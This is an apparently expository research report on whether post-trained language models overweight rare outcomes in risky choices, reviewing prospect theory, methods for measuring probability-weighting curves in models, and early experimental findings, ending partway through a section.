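# Do post-trained language models overweight rare outcomes in risky choices?

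## Expected value, decision weights and post-training

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person can fully insure against a 1% chance of losing $400, and can also buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $400. The risk costs $4 on average and the ticket brings in $4 on average, so someone who went by expected value alone would pay up to $4 for either the insurance or the ticket.

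People tend to treat a small chance of a large gain or loss as if it were worth more than its expected value. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 25 graduate students many choices between gambles and sure amounts. They used the choices to estimate each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For the median student, a 1% chance of winning $400 was as good as a sure gain of $12, and a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as a sure loss of $14. The expected gain or loss is only $4 in each case, so the students acted as if a 1% chance were at least three times as large as it is.

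Language models increasingly face choices like this. A model may advise a patient on a drug with a rare side effect, or, working as an agent on someone's computer, decide whether to run a command that has a small chance of deleting something important. Giving that chance too much weight wastes effort, and giving it too little makes an accident more likely. Developers train these models on human writing and then, in part, on human judgements of their answers, so the models may have picked up the human habit. Finding out requires defining the habit carefully, because a chooser could pay $14 to avoid an expected loss of $4 for several different reasons.

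### Expected utility and its limits

The oldest explanation concerns the payoffs and leaves the odds alone. A loss of $400 may hurt a person more than a hundred times as much as a loss of $4, perhaps because the rent is due. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on its modern footing in 1944, allows for this by replacing each payoff x with its utility u(x):

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

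If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is averse to risk and will pay more than the expected value for insurance. But the same utility curve makes the lottery ticket worth less than $4. A curve on which each further dollar adds more utility explains buying the ticket but not the insurance.

There is also a kind of choice that no utility curve can explain. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Drazen Prelec in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a gamble with a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000 to a plain 34% chance of $20,000. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Preferring the 2% chance requires

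0.02 u(20,000) > 0.01 u(30,000).

Preferring the mixed gamble to the 34% chance requires

0.01 u(30,000) + 0.32 u(20,000) > 0.34 u(20,000),

and taking 0.32 u(20,000) from both sides leaves 0.01 u(30,000) > 0.02 u(20,000), which is the exact opposite. A person who holds both preferences must be treating the probabilities themselves unevenly, so that the step from 1% to 2% counts for more than the step from 33% to 34%.

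### The weighting function

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, builds this unevenness in. It measures payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the chooser's present position, and multiplies the value of each payoff by a decision weight, w(p), where expected utility would use the probability p. The 1992 paper gave the weight a formula with a single parameter, γ (gamma):

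w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the denominator is 1 and w(p) equals p. When γ is below 1, the curve is an inverse S, above p for small probabilities and below p for large ones. When γ is above 1, the pattern reverses and rare outcomes are underweighted. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each student's choices and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

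For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01 to the power 0.61 is about 0.060, and 0.99 to the same power is about 0.994. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61 is about 1.090. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives a decision weight of about 0.055, five and a half times the true probability. For a 0.1% chance, the weight is about 0.0145, more than fourteen times the true probability, so the proportional distortion grows as the outcome gets rarer. The same arithmetic gives the other weights below.

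| Stated probability | Weight on a gain (γ = 0.61) | Weight on a loss (γ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.45% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

These figures apply directly to a gamble with one prize or one loss and nothing otherwise. For gambles with more outcomes, the 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, ranks the gains from best to worst. It weights each gain by w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). It treats losses in the same way, ranking them from the worst upwards. Tversky and Kahneman made the change because weighting each probability separately extends poorly to gambles with many outcomes and can lead a chooser to prefer a plainly inferior gamble.

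### The fourfold pattern

A curve of this shape predicts four attitudes to risk. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, explains that extra weight on small probabilities makes rare gains more attractive and rare losses more frightening. Too little weight on large probabilities makes likely gains less attractive and likely losses easier to gamble with. The students' median certainty equivalents for gambles over $100 show all four:

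| | Chance of winning $100 | Chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (expected value $5) | As good as $14: seeks the risk | As bad as losing $8: avoids the risk |
| 95% (expected value $95) | As good as $78: avoids the risk | As bad as losing $84: seeks the risk |

Someone facing a 95% chance of losing $100 would rather keep the gamble than pay $90 to avoid it, like a defendant who turns down a fair settlement in a case they are almost certain to lose. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. The pattern is useful for testing a language model because a model that was simply risk-averse would avoid risk in all four cells. Only a switch between avoiding and seeking risk from one row to the other, for both gains and losses, indicates decision weights.

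### How firm the human estimates are

Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment with large real payoffs to answer the objection that students choosing between imaginary sums have little reason to think hard. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran it in Beijing, where the best-paid subjects earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, subjects still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

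Later evidence supports the broad shape of the curve. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering some 52,000 people in 69 countries. Their average for sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. This measure is closely related to γ but not identical to it, because the papers used several different weighting formulas. They put the probability that a new study of the same kind would find a value below 1 at about 99%, but how far below is much harder to predict. Study characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity, and the strongest predictor among them was the method of asking. Some economists now suspect that part of the curve comes from noisy perception of the numbers and has little to do with preference.

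The evidence is thinnest for the rarest outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the weights for 1% and 0.1% are extrapolations. Together with the value function fitted to the same data, the formula predicts certainty equivalents of about $15 for a 1% chance of winning $400 and about $10 for a 1% chance of losing it. The students' median answers were $12 for the gain and $14 for the loss, which reverses the predicted order. The median student also treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, only $1 more than the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman warn that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

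The estimated weight of a rare outcome also depends on the choice of formula. Imai and colleagues point out that two of the most common alternatives, one of them Prelec's, are hard to tell apart except at extreme probabilities, which experimenters rarely include. With a sensitivity of 0.68 and no other adjustment, a 0.1% chance gets a weight of about 2.4% under Prelec's formula and about 0.9% under the other. Any claim that a language model overweights a one-in-a-thousand disaster "as people do" therefore relies on a rather imprecise human benchmark.

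### Four explanations for one cautious choice

The person in the earlier example pays $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. We can infer very little about their reason from the payment alone.

The person may have the probability wrong. Someone who believes the chance is 3.5% will find $14 exactly fair and is weighing the loss correctly, given that belief. Better information would correct that mistake, whereas someone with a distorted decision weight knows the chance is 1% and still acts as if it were larger. Experimenters try to rule out misestimation by stating the odds, but this works less well when the odds are given in words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, draw on a survey in which people interpreted "highly unlikely" as 10% and "unlikely" as 25%. To measure how language models interpret such phrases, they had each model choose between a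 numerical chance and a verbal chance of the same prize. Because the prizes are equal, any weighting curve applies to both options alike, so the number at which the model has no preference is the probability it assigns to the phrase.

Utility curvature can also explain the $14 payment, but only if losing $400 hurts a hundred times as much as losing $14, although it is only about 29 times as large a loss. That is possible for someone close to ruin. But a person whose losses hurt more and more as they grow should also pay over $95 to escape a 95% chance of losing $100, and the median student would pay no more than $84. Curvature can therefore explain a single cautious choice, but not how the same person responds to the same kind of loss at high probability. Researchers cannot distinguish curvature from weighting if they test only small probabilities.

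Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much. Their students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other side of the bet paid about $200. Brown, Imai and colleagues later averaged 607 estimates and got 1.955. Loss aversion cannot explain the $14 payment if the person sees the payment itself as a loss, because the multiplier then applies to both options and cancels out.

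Loss aversion matters a great deal in choices that mix gains with losses. Suppose someone offers a person $8 to take on a 1% risk of losing $400. The person then has a 99% chance of gaining $8 and a 1% chance of losing $392, for an expected value of $4. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and nothing else is distorted, the gain contributes 7.92 and the loss takes away 8.82, so the person refuses. A person with no loss aversion but with the human weights from the table would refuse too. Many real decisions about agents also set a modest benefit against a small chance of harm, and a refusal in these cases is weak evidence of overweighting because loss aversion could also explain it.

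Wang and colleagues apply the human formulas to language models almost unchanged, with one parameter for curvature, one for loss aversion and γ for the decision weights. They caution that researchers have often assumed, without checking, that the theory fits language models. A program can fit a γ to any set of answers, even answers that follow no stable rule.

### The stages of training

A language model starts as a base model, which its developers train to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. At this stage, they don't label which continuations are good advice. When asked about a lottery, a base model continues the text the way similar texts tend to continue.

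Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example questions with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those answers. Preference optimisation instead uses comparisons in which raters, either people or models, pick the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

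Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass tests. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This is the main way to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In this report, "conversational model" means a chat model without such training.

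### Why a model might inherit human weights

The most obvious way a model could come to overweight rare outcomes is by learning from human text. People write about winning the lottery far more often than about losing it, and about plane crashes far more often than about uneventful flights. They also write down their reasons for buying insurance. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) argues that models absorb a wide range of human behaviour from such material and may serve as implicit models of people. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4 played a person who could accept or refuse a share of $10. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive amount, but an agent trained on GPT-4's answers turned down offers below about 20%, much as people do. However, the prompt had told GPT-4 to impersonate a human, so the result shows that it could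 reproduce a human pattern on request but is weak evidence of how it chooses otherwise. Training text also contains probability textbooks and many explanations of prospect theory that present the inverse S as an error.

Human judgements could add further overweighting. A rater who gives a 1% side effect the weight of a 4% one will tend to prefer the answer that dwells on it, and preference optimisation will make such answers more common. This can happen even if the rater never sees a lottery. Raters may also favour warnings for reasons unrelated to probability, such as that they sound responsible. Training would then make the model's answers sound cautious without teaching it any particular probability weighting. Such a model would probably warn against rare losses without showing a matching preference for rare gains.

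Training on tasks with checkable answers probably pushes models towards expected value instead. A gamble with stated odds is close to a school arithmetic problem, and a model trained to get those right may compute the expected value and choose by it. The method doesn't guarantee this, because developers can choose what to reward. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) deliberately designed learning algorithms to maximise a prospect-theory score that includes human decision weights, so that a system such as a traffic controller would serve travellers according to their actual preferences.

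## How a weighting curve is measured in a language model

These influences have opposing effects, so only measurement can show how much weight a trained model gives to a rare outcome. Researchers infer the weight from the model's choices between gambles, using methods that economists developed for people. The researchers' decisions at each step can change the resulting curve.

### From choices to a curve

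The researcher estimates the certainty equivalent of each of a set of gambles that offer a stated probability of a prize and nothing otherwise. One way is to use a price list, a table that pairs the gamble with a rising series of sure amounts. If a model chooses a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $8, but chooses a sure $10 over the gamble, its certainty equivalent lies between $8 and $10, and the researcher would normally record the midpoint, $9.

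The spacing between amounts on the list limits how precisely researchers can measure a model's weighting. Suppose a model values a 1% chance of $100 at exactly its expected value, $1, and the list rises in steps of $5. The model switches between $0 and $5, and the researcher records the midpoint, $2.50, so the model appears to give the 1% chance two and a half times its proper weight.

Turning a certainty equivalent (CE) into a decision weight requires an assumption about utility. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the general relation for a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount z otherwise:

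CE = u⁻¹[w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(z)]

When z is zero and utility is a power of the payoff, u(x) = x^α, this simplifies to w(p) = (CE/x)^α. If α is 1, so that every dollar adds the same utility, a certainty equivalent of $9 for a 5% chance of $100 implies a weight of 9%. If α is 0.8, the same $9 implies a weight of about 15%.

The other common method is to ask the model many times to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, and count how often it takes the gamble. The answers vary because a language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution. The researcher repeats the question with different sure amounts, and the certainty equivalent is the amount at which the model takes the gamble half the time. This requires many answers, since with 20 per question the standard error on a true rate of 50% is about 11 percentage points. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large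 Language Models* (2025) derives certainty equivalents from such points of indifference, then finds the utility and weighting parameters that best fit them, separately for gains and losses.

Other studies fit the choice rates directly. They need a rule that links the difference in value between two options to the rate of choice, and the usual one is logistic:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k[U(A) − U(B)]))

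Here U is the value of an option after utility and decision weights, and k measures how sharply the chooser responds to differences in value. A chooser with α = 1 and the human γ of 0.61 values a 5% chance of $100 at about $13. If the alternative is a sure $5, this chooser takes the gamble 84% of the time with k = 0.2 but only 54% of the time with k = 0.02. The decision weight is the same in both cases, so one question is not enough to tell weak weighting from noisy choice. Varying the sure amount separates the two, because with either k the chooser takes the gamble half the time when the sure amount is about $13.

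*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of reasoning and conversational models, jointly estimates utility curvature, γ, and separate values of k for gains and losses by minimising squared error. The paper also describes the more standard version, which has a single k and a multiplier for loss aversion. The two versions are mathematically equivalent for gambles that contain only losses, because the multiplier scales k. A model that answers more decisively about losses than about gains can therefore look loss-averse.

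### Which gambles can reveal a weight

Gambles at even odds reveal almost nothing about rare outcomes. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the weight of a 50% chance simplifies to

w(0.5) = 2^(1 − γ − 1/γ)

and swapping γ for 1/γ leaves this unchanged. A γ of 0.7 and a γ of 1.43 both give a 50% chance a weight of 46%. But the first gives a 1% chance a weight of 3.8%, and the second gives it 0.14%, about 27 times less. An experiment with only 50/50 gambles cannot distinguish a chooser who greatly overweights rare disasters from one who nearly ignores them. It cannot even establish that the chooser distorts probabilities at all, since a slightly curved utility (α = 0.89) and correct weights would produce the same choices.

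Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to solve programming tasks, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half. They also asked each model to estimate its chance of success, which let them separate misjudged odds from attitudes to risk. All the models were overconfident, but given their own estimates, their decisions roughly fitted expected-utility maximisation, and many of the larger models were risk-averse. The experiment was not designed to measure a weighting curve, and because its odds were roughly even, it doesn't show how a model would weigh a 1% chance of a large loss.

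Standard risk questionnaires can also score expected-value maximization as risk seeking. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) began with a questionnaire that includes a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option counts as the most risk-seeking answer, but a model that simply maximized expected value would also choose it, because its expected value of $5,000 is by far the highest.

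As with the $14 insurance payment, separating utility curvature from probability weighting requires high probabilities as well as low ones. If a model values a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a weight of 14% with α = 1 fits, but so does a correct weight of 5% with α = 1.52. Under the second explanation, a 95% chance of $100 is worth about $97, whereas under inverse-S weighting it is worth less than its expected value of $95.

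General optimism can also inflate the weight of a rare prize. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) allows for this with a third parameter, δ, which shifts the weight on the better prize up or down. *Theory as data compression* uses a version of Prelec's formula with such a parameter, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ). With γ = 1 and δ = 0.7, a 5% chance of a prize gets a weight of 12%, close to the human 13%, but a 95% chance gets 96%, compared with the human 79%. A chooser with these weights just likes gambles, yet fitting a formula with γ alone would give it a mild inverse S.

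Losses help to tell these cases apart. An inverse-S chooser overweights rare gains and rare losses alike, whereas an optimist underweights the rare loss.

Some of the probabilities also need to be below 5%, where the common weighting formulas diverge. Random generation seldom produces gambles with probabilities this low. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, drew gambles over $0, $50 and $100 in which every combination of probabilities was equally likely. Only about one in fifty of those gambles gives the $100 prize a probability below 1%. *Theory as data compression* makes the more general point that an unbalanced set of lotteries can make one theory of choice easier to recover from the data than another.

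### Reading preferences from token scores

Repeated sampling is slow, and for some models it is unnecessary. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary before producing the next one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, required each model to answer with a single token, A or B. At their setting for randomness, the two scores determine the odds of the two answers:

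P(A) / P(B) = e^(score of A − score of B)

This is the logistic choice rule again, with the gap between the scores in place of k[U(A) − U(B)]. An economist studying people has to estimate that quantity from many choices, but a single run of an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, gives it exactly. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open-weight models. They also tested five private models, mostly by sampling 20 to 50 answers per question.

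The models chose between investment portfolios. One, for example, offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offered 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. (The standard deviation measures how widely returns spread around their average.) Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − b(μ² + σ²)

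where a positive b means risk aversion. A chooser with b of about 0.017 would be indifferent between the two portfolios above. All twelve models had a positive b, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. So all of them were risk-averse, but by this formula all of them would still take the riskier portfolio in the example.

These results cannot reveal w(p), because a mean and a standard deviation do not determine the probability of any particular return. All three of the following portfolios have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%:

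| Portfolio | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% chance of losing 5% | 50% chance of gaining 15% |
| Rare crash | 1% chance of losing 94.5% | 99% chance of gaining 6% |
| Rare windfall | 1% chance of gaining 104.5% | 99% chance of gaining 4% |

Someone who overweights rare outcomes would be wary of the crash and attracted to the windfall. But the three portfolios would look identical in Buchanan and Foster's prompts, and their formula gives all three the same value, so the b they estimate measures a dislike of spread in general. The scoring method would work just as well on lotteries with stated odds. Zhu and colleagues use much the same method, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" for gambles with 5% and 80% chances.

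Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method recovers a known value of b. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, one to choose as if b were 0.0045 and the other as if b were 0.0001. On portfolios outside the training set, they estimated b at 0.00456 and 0.000087, respectively. Both estimates are close, though they miss by more than the reported sampling error. The method evidently works when a model's choices follow the assumed formula.

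### How noise can imitate a weighting curve

Noise is a harder problem, because it can bend the curve in the very direction that researchers are looking for. Imagine a chooser that can work out every expected value but shades its answers towards the middle of a price list running from $0 to $100. If its certainty equivalent is 80% expected value and 20% midpoint, it values

- a 5% chance of $100 at 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $50 = $14
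- a 95% chance of $100 at 0.8 × $95 + 0.2 × $50 = $86.

The chooser appears to seek risk when the prize is unlikely and avoid it when the prize is likely. With losses, the same arithmetic gives −$14 and −$86, which completes the fourfold pattern. Fitting the 1992 formula to the two gains by least squares gives a γ of about 0.69, well within the human range, even though this chooser has no distorted decision weights. The error is proportionally largest for the rarest outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of $100 is valued at $10.80, nearly eleven times its expected value.

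Enke and Graeber (2023) argue in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that something like this happens in people. In their account, a person who finds a problem hard combines a noisy estimate of the best answer with an intermediate default. In one experiment, 500 people priced lotteries with stated chances from 1% to 99%. After each answer, they said how certain they were that the lottery's true worth to them lay within 50 cents of their price.

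People expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their decisions, and the more doubt they had, the less the prices they put on lotteries changed with the odds. When people had no doubt, the median decision showed essentially no probability weighting. Enke and Graeber also made the lotteries harder to evaluate by writing the odds as algebraic expressions or splitting the lottery into stages. This increased both doubt and distortion, which is hard to explain if the weights are a fixed preference.

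*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless versions of them, called "mirrors". In a typical lottery, 10 of 100 boxes contain $25, the other 90 are empty, and the participant receives the contents of one box picked at random. The mirror has the same boxes but pays the average of their contents, a certain $2.50. People misvalued mirrors in the same pattern as lotteries, and those who misvalued mirrors more also tended to misvalue lotteries more. Oprea concluded that much of the classic evidence reflects mistakes people make when a valuation is difficult.

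Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, replied that the experiment had confused its participants. Three-quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest largely valued the mirrors at expected value and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of all participants valued a strictly better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25. In earlier experiments, about 3% did so. Among participants who had made no comprehension errors, the figure was still 12%.

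Oprea replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. In the same error-free group, the average valuation of the mirrors still departs from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated. Oprea also points out that the questions were meant to correct misunderstandings before the experiment began, so an early error need not mean lasting confusion.

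The choice between average and median matters because random answers can move the average without moving the median. Suppose a chooser values a 5% chance of $100 at $5 four times out of five and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $100. The average answer is $14, as before, but the median is $5. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of the deviations from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts. Random answers would also deviate mostly in that direction, because most prices on a price list are above the expected value of an unlikely prize and below that of a likely one. The averages therefore do not show that most people share the bias.

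But noise probably does not explain the whole human pattern either. Simonsohn notes that random answers to a plain A-or-B question push the results towards 50:50, and so away from prospect theory's predictions. George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment with this kind of question. People were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, and showed no such difference with mirrors. This only partly supported prospect theory, because just half of the participants took the lottery with a 10% chance.

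This is a good reason to prefer A-or-B choices to stated prices when testing language models. Suppose the erratic chooser above picks at random one time in five and otherwise goes by expected value. It will choose a 5% chance of $100 about 90% of the time when the sure amount is below $5, and about 10% of the time when it is above $5. The rate still crosses 50% at $5, so the noise doesn't shift the certainty equivalent.

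Researchers can also run checks on a model that would be difficult with people. They can ask the same question a thousand times, without the model remembering its earlier answers, to see whether a distortion appears in every answer or comes from occasional erratic ones. They can also ask the model to value a riskless version of a gamble, where any distortion cannot be due to its attitude to risk.

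### Order, wording and refusals

Plain choices are also problematic because many models favour an option for its label or position. When Buchanan and Foster offered identical portfolios as A and B, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one label.

This bias mainly affects close calls, which are the comparisons used to find certainty equivalents. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair to the open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. It never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the formula gave both portfolios the same value.

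A bias toward the first option distorts the measured weights of rare outcomes most. Suppose the gamble always comes first and this adds $5 to its apparent value. A 5% chance of $100 will then appear to be worth $10, twice its expected value, while a 95% chance will appear to be worth $100, only about 5% above its expected value.

Asking every question in both orders corrects for position bias. Suppose A's score is 1.5 higher than B's in one order and 0.5 lower after the options swap labels. Half the difference between the two gaps (1.5 and −0.5) is 1.0, which is the model's preference for the option first labelled A. Half their sum is 0.5, which is the bonus for being A. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order, which stops position from favouring the gamble overall but leaves the bias in the data as extra noise.

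Wording can matter even more. Buchanan and Foster tried three phrasings of the same portfolio question. For Gemma 4, an open model from Google, b stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, b was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with neutral synonyms and 0.00015 in a compact layout. The highest of these three values is about sixty times the lowest, whereas the twelve models differed from one another by a factor of less than four.

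A model's measured preferences also depend on how it is asked, as people's do. Zhu and colleagues asked one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to state certainty equivalents for gambles over $0, $50 and $100. They also had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of these gambles, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other with a new one. The two methods produced clearly different maps of which gambles the model preferred, and the map from stated amounts was much coarser.

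Zhu and colleagues then tested attitudes to risk with four gambles from the classic research on the fourfold pattern. One offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. A model may well have read this problem in training, along with the usual human answer and an explanation of why that answer departs from expected value, so its choice could come from recalling either. Using new amounts and probabilities reduces this risk. Another gamble offers a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The expected values are equal, so a model choosing by expected value would have no reason to prefer either option, and position bias could determine its choice.

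Some answers are neither A nor B. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, and Buchanan and Foster used only the two valid labels in their estimates. Dropping the other answers is harmless if they are spread evenly over the gambles, but a model might refuse mainly when the losses are large. If 40 of 100 answers are refusals and 45 of the other 60 choose the sure loss, the measured rate of choosing the sure loss is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how the model would have chosen in the 40 cases it refused.

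Reasoning before answering can also change the result. When Buchanan and Foster had four open models explain their reasoning before answering, all four became more decisive and the position bias grew. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Reasoning also makes the token scores less informative, because once a model has written an argument for A, the final scores mostly reflect that argument. The researcher therefore has to sample the whole answer many times.

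### Checking the fit

A study has to show that its formula predicts the model's choices before it interprets the parameters. Wang, Li and Chen fitted many families of utility function to the choices of six small open models and tested the predictions on new lotteries. The best family predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where guessing would get about half. They warn that many earlier studies interpreted parameters without closely checking the fit. Their basic formula multiplies each outcome's utility by its stated probability, so distorted decision weights could show up only as a strangely shaped utility function or a poor fit.

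The fit also depends on the choice of gambles. When Buchanan and Foster selected pairs of portfolios to give precise estimates, their formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps. With randomly drawn pairs, it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of b barely changed.

A close fit is weak evidence for decision weights if the formula can fit almost anything. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* compares the full prospect-theory formula with simpler versions that fix one or more parameters at 1, the value each would have for someone who chooses by expected value. To test whether a language model distorts probabilities, researchers can fit the formula once with γ free and once with γ fixed at 1, then compare how well each version predicts choices on gambles not used in the fitting.

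### A checklist for judging a study

- The odds are explicit numbers and cover a wide range, with some below 5% and some above 90%.
- Gains and losses both appear, and the study reports them separately.
- Each question appears in both orders and in more than one wording, and the amounts do not come from well-known textbook problems.
- The main evidence comes from A-or-B choices. If it comes from stated prices, the study reports medians as well as averages and includes a test for noise, such as riskless mirrors.
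- The study counts refusals and other invalid answers for each type of gamble.
- It specifies whether the models reasoned before answering, and ideally tests them both ways.
- The formula predicts new choices well, and predicts them better with γ free than with γ fixed at 1.

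## What lottery experiments have found

Few published experiments meet all of these standards. Most measure risk aversion or loss aversion without estimating a weighting curve, and the few that estimate one rarely test probabilities below 10%. The models have also changed quickly. In 2024, some seemed to weight probabilities roughly as people do, but most of the leading models of 2026 pick the option with the higher expected value when the stakes are low.

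### The first estimates, from 2024

Two studies from 2024 fitted weighting curves to models that are now several generations old. Their numbers are out of date, but later researchers reused one of the designs.

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro on three lists of paired gambles from an economic experiment in Vietnam. In every row of the first list, one option pays $20 with a 30% chance and $5 otherwise. The second option has a 10% chance of a bigger prize, which rises from $34 in the first row to $850 in the last, and pays $2 otherwise. Someone maximizing expected value would switch to the second option once the prize passes $77. The second list uses chances of 70% and 90%, and the third mixes gains and losses at even odds to measure loss aversion. Each model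 completed the lists 300 times, giving only the row at which it would switch options in each list.

Jia and colleagues used Prelec's formula with δ fixed at 1, so a γ below 1 again means an inverse S. They repeated the experiment after asking the models to consider the preferences of an imaginary person with a given age, sex, education, marital status and type of home area. The table gives the average γ for each version, and the weight on a 10% chance implied by the first version's average.

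| | γ, plain prompt | Implied weight on a 10% chance | γ, imaginary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 7% | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 15% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 13% | 1.22 |
| Human sample | 0.69 | 17% | |

With the plain prompt, Claude and Gemini overweighted a 10% chance, though somewhat less than people do, and GPT-4 Turbo underweighted it. When the prompt included a few demographic details of an imaginary person, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted the chance and Gemini underweighted it. Because these details can reverse the direction, it is hard to treat either result as the model's own weighting.

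The method also can't test how well the formula fits, because the switching rows in the first two lists are just enough to determine γ and the utility curvature. At least one of the published figures must also be wrong. Claude's estimates are reported to range from 0.56 to 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.26, but a standard deviation can't be larger than about half the range.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models on 56 gambles, each paired with seven sure amounts. They kept only models that switched consistently between gamble and sure amount in more than 80% of their answers, which left GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They then fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the certainty equivalents, with an R² of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo. Neither model distorted the odds of gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo showed a stronger inverse S than people do.

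The result for gains is weaker than it looks because the prompt included the gamble's expected value. The published example describes a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, then gives the expected value as −$95. A model that only compares this number with the sure amounts will show no distortion.

The result for losses has other problems. Ross and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo evaluated losses less reliably than GPT-4 and sometimes chose against its own stated strategy. Erratic answers alone can produce an inverse S. The sure amounts were also far apart. In the same example, the two largest sure losses are $82.29 and $100. A model that chooses by expected value accepts the first and rejects the second. If the midpoint, $91.15, is recorded as its answer, the implied weight on the 90% chance is only 82%, not far from the human 77%. GPT-4 saw the same amounts, so the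 spacing cannot explain why the two models differed, but it could exaggerate the distortion in both.

### Scenario wording and verbal odds

Two studies in 2025 changed the wording around the gamble and found that measured attitudes to risk changed too. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave models stories about business, sport, careers and international crises, each with a choice between three courses of action of equal expected value. In the sporting version, these were a certain half-point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. Half the prompts presented the outcomes as gains and half as losses averted. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 without it each answered every version 25 times.

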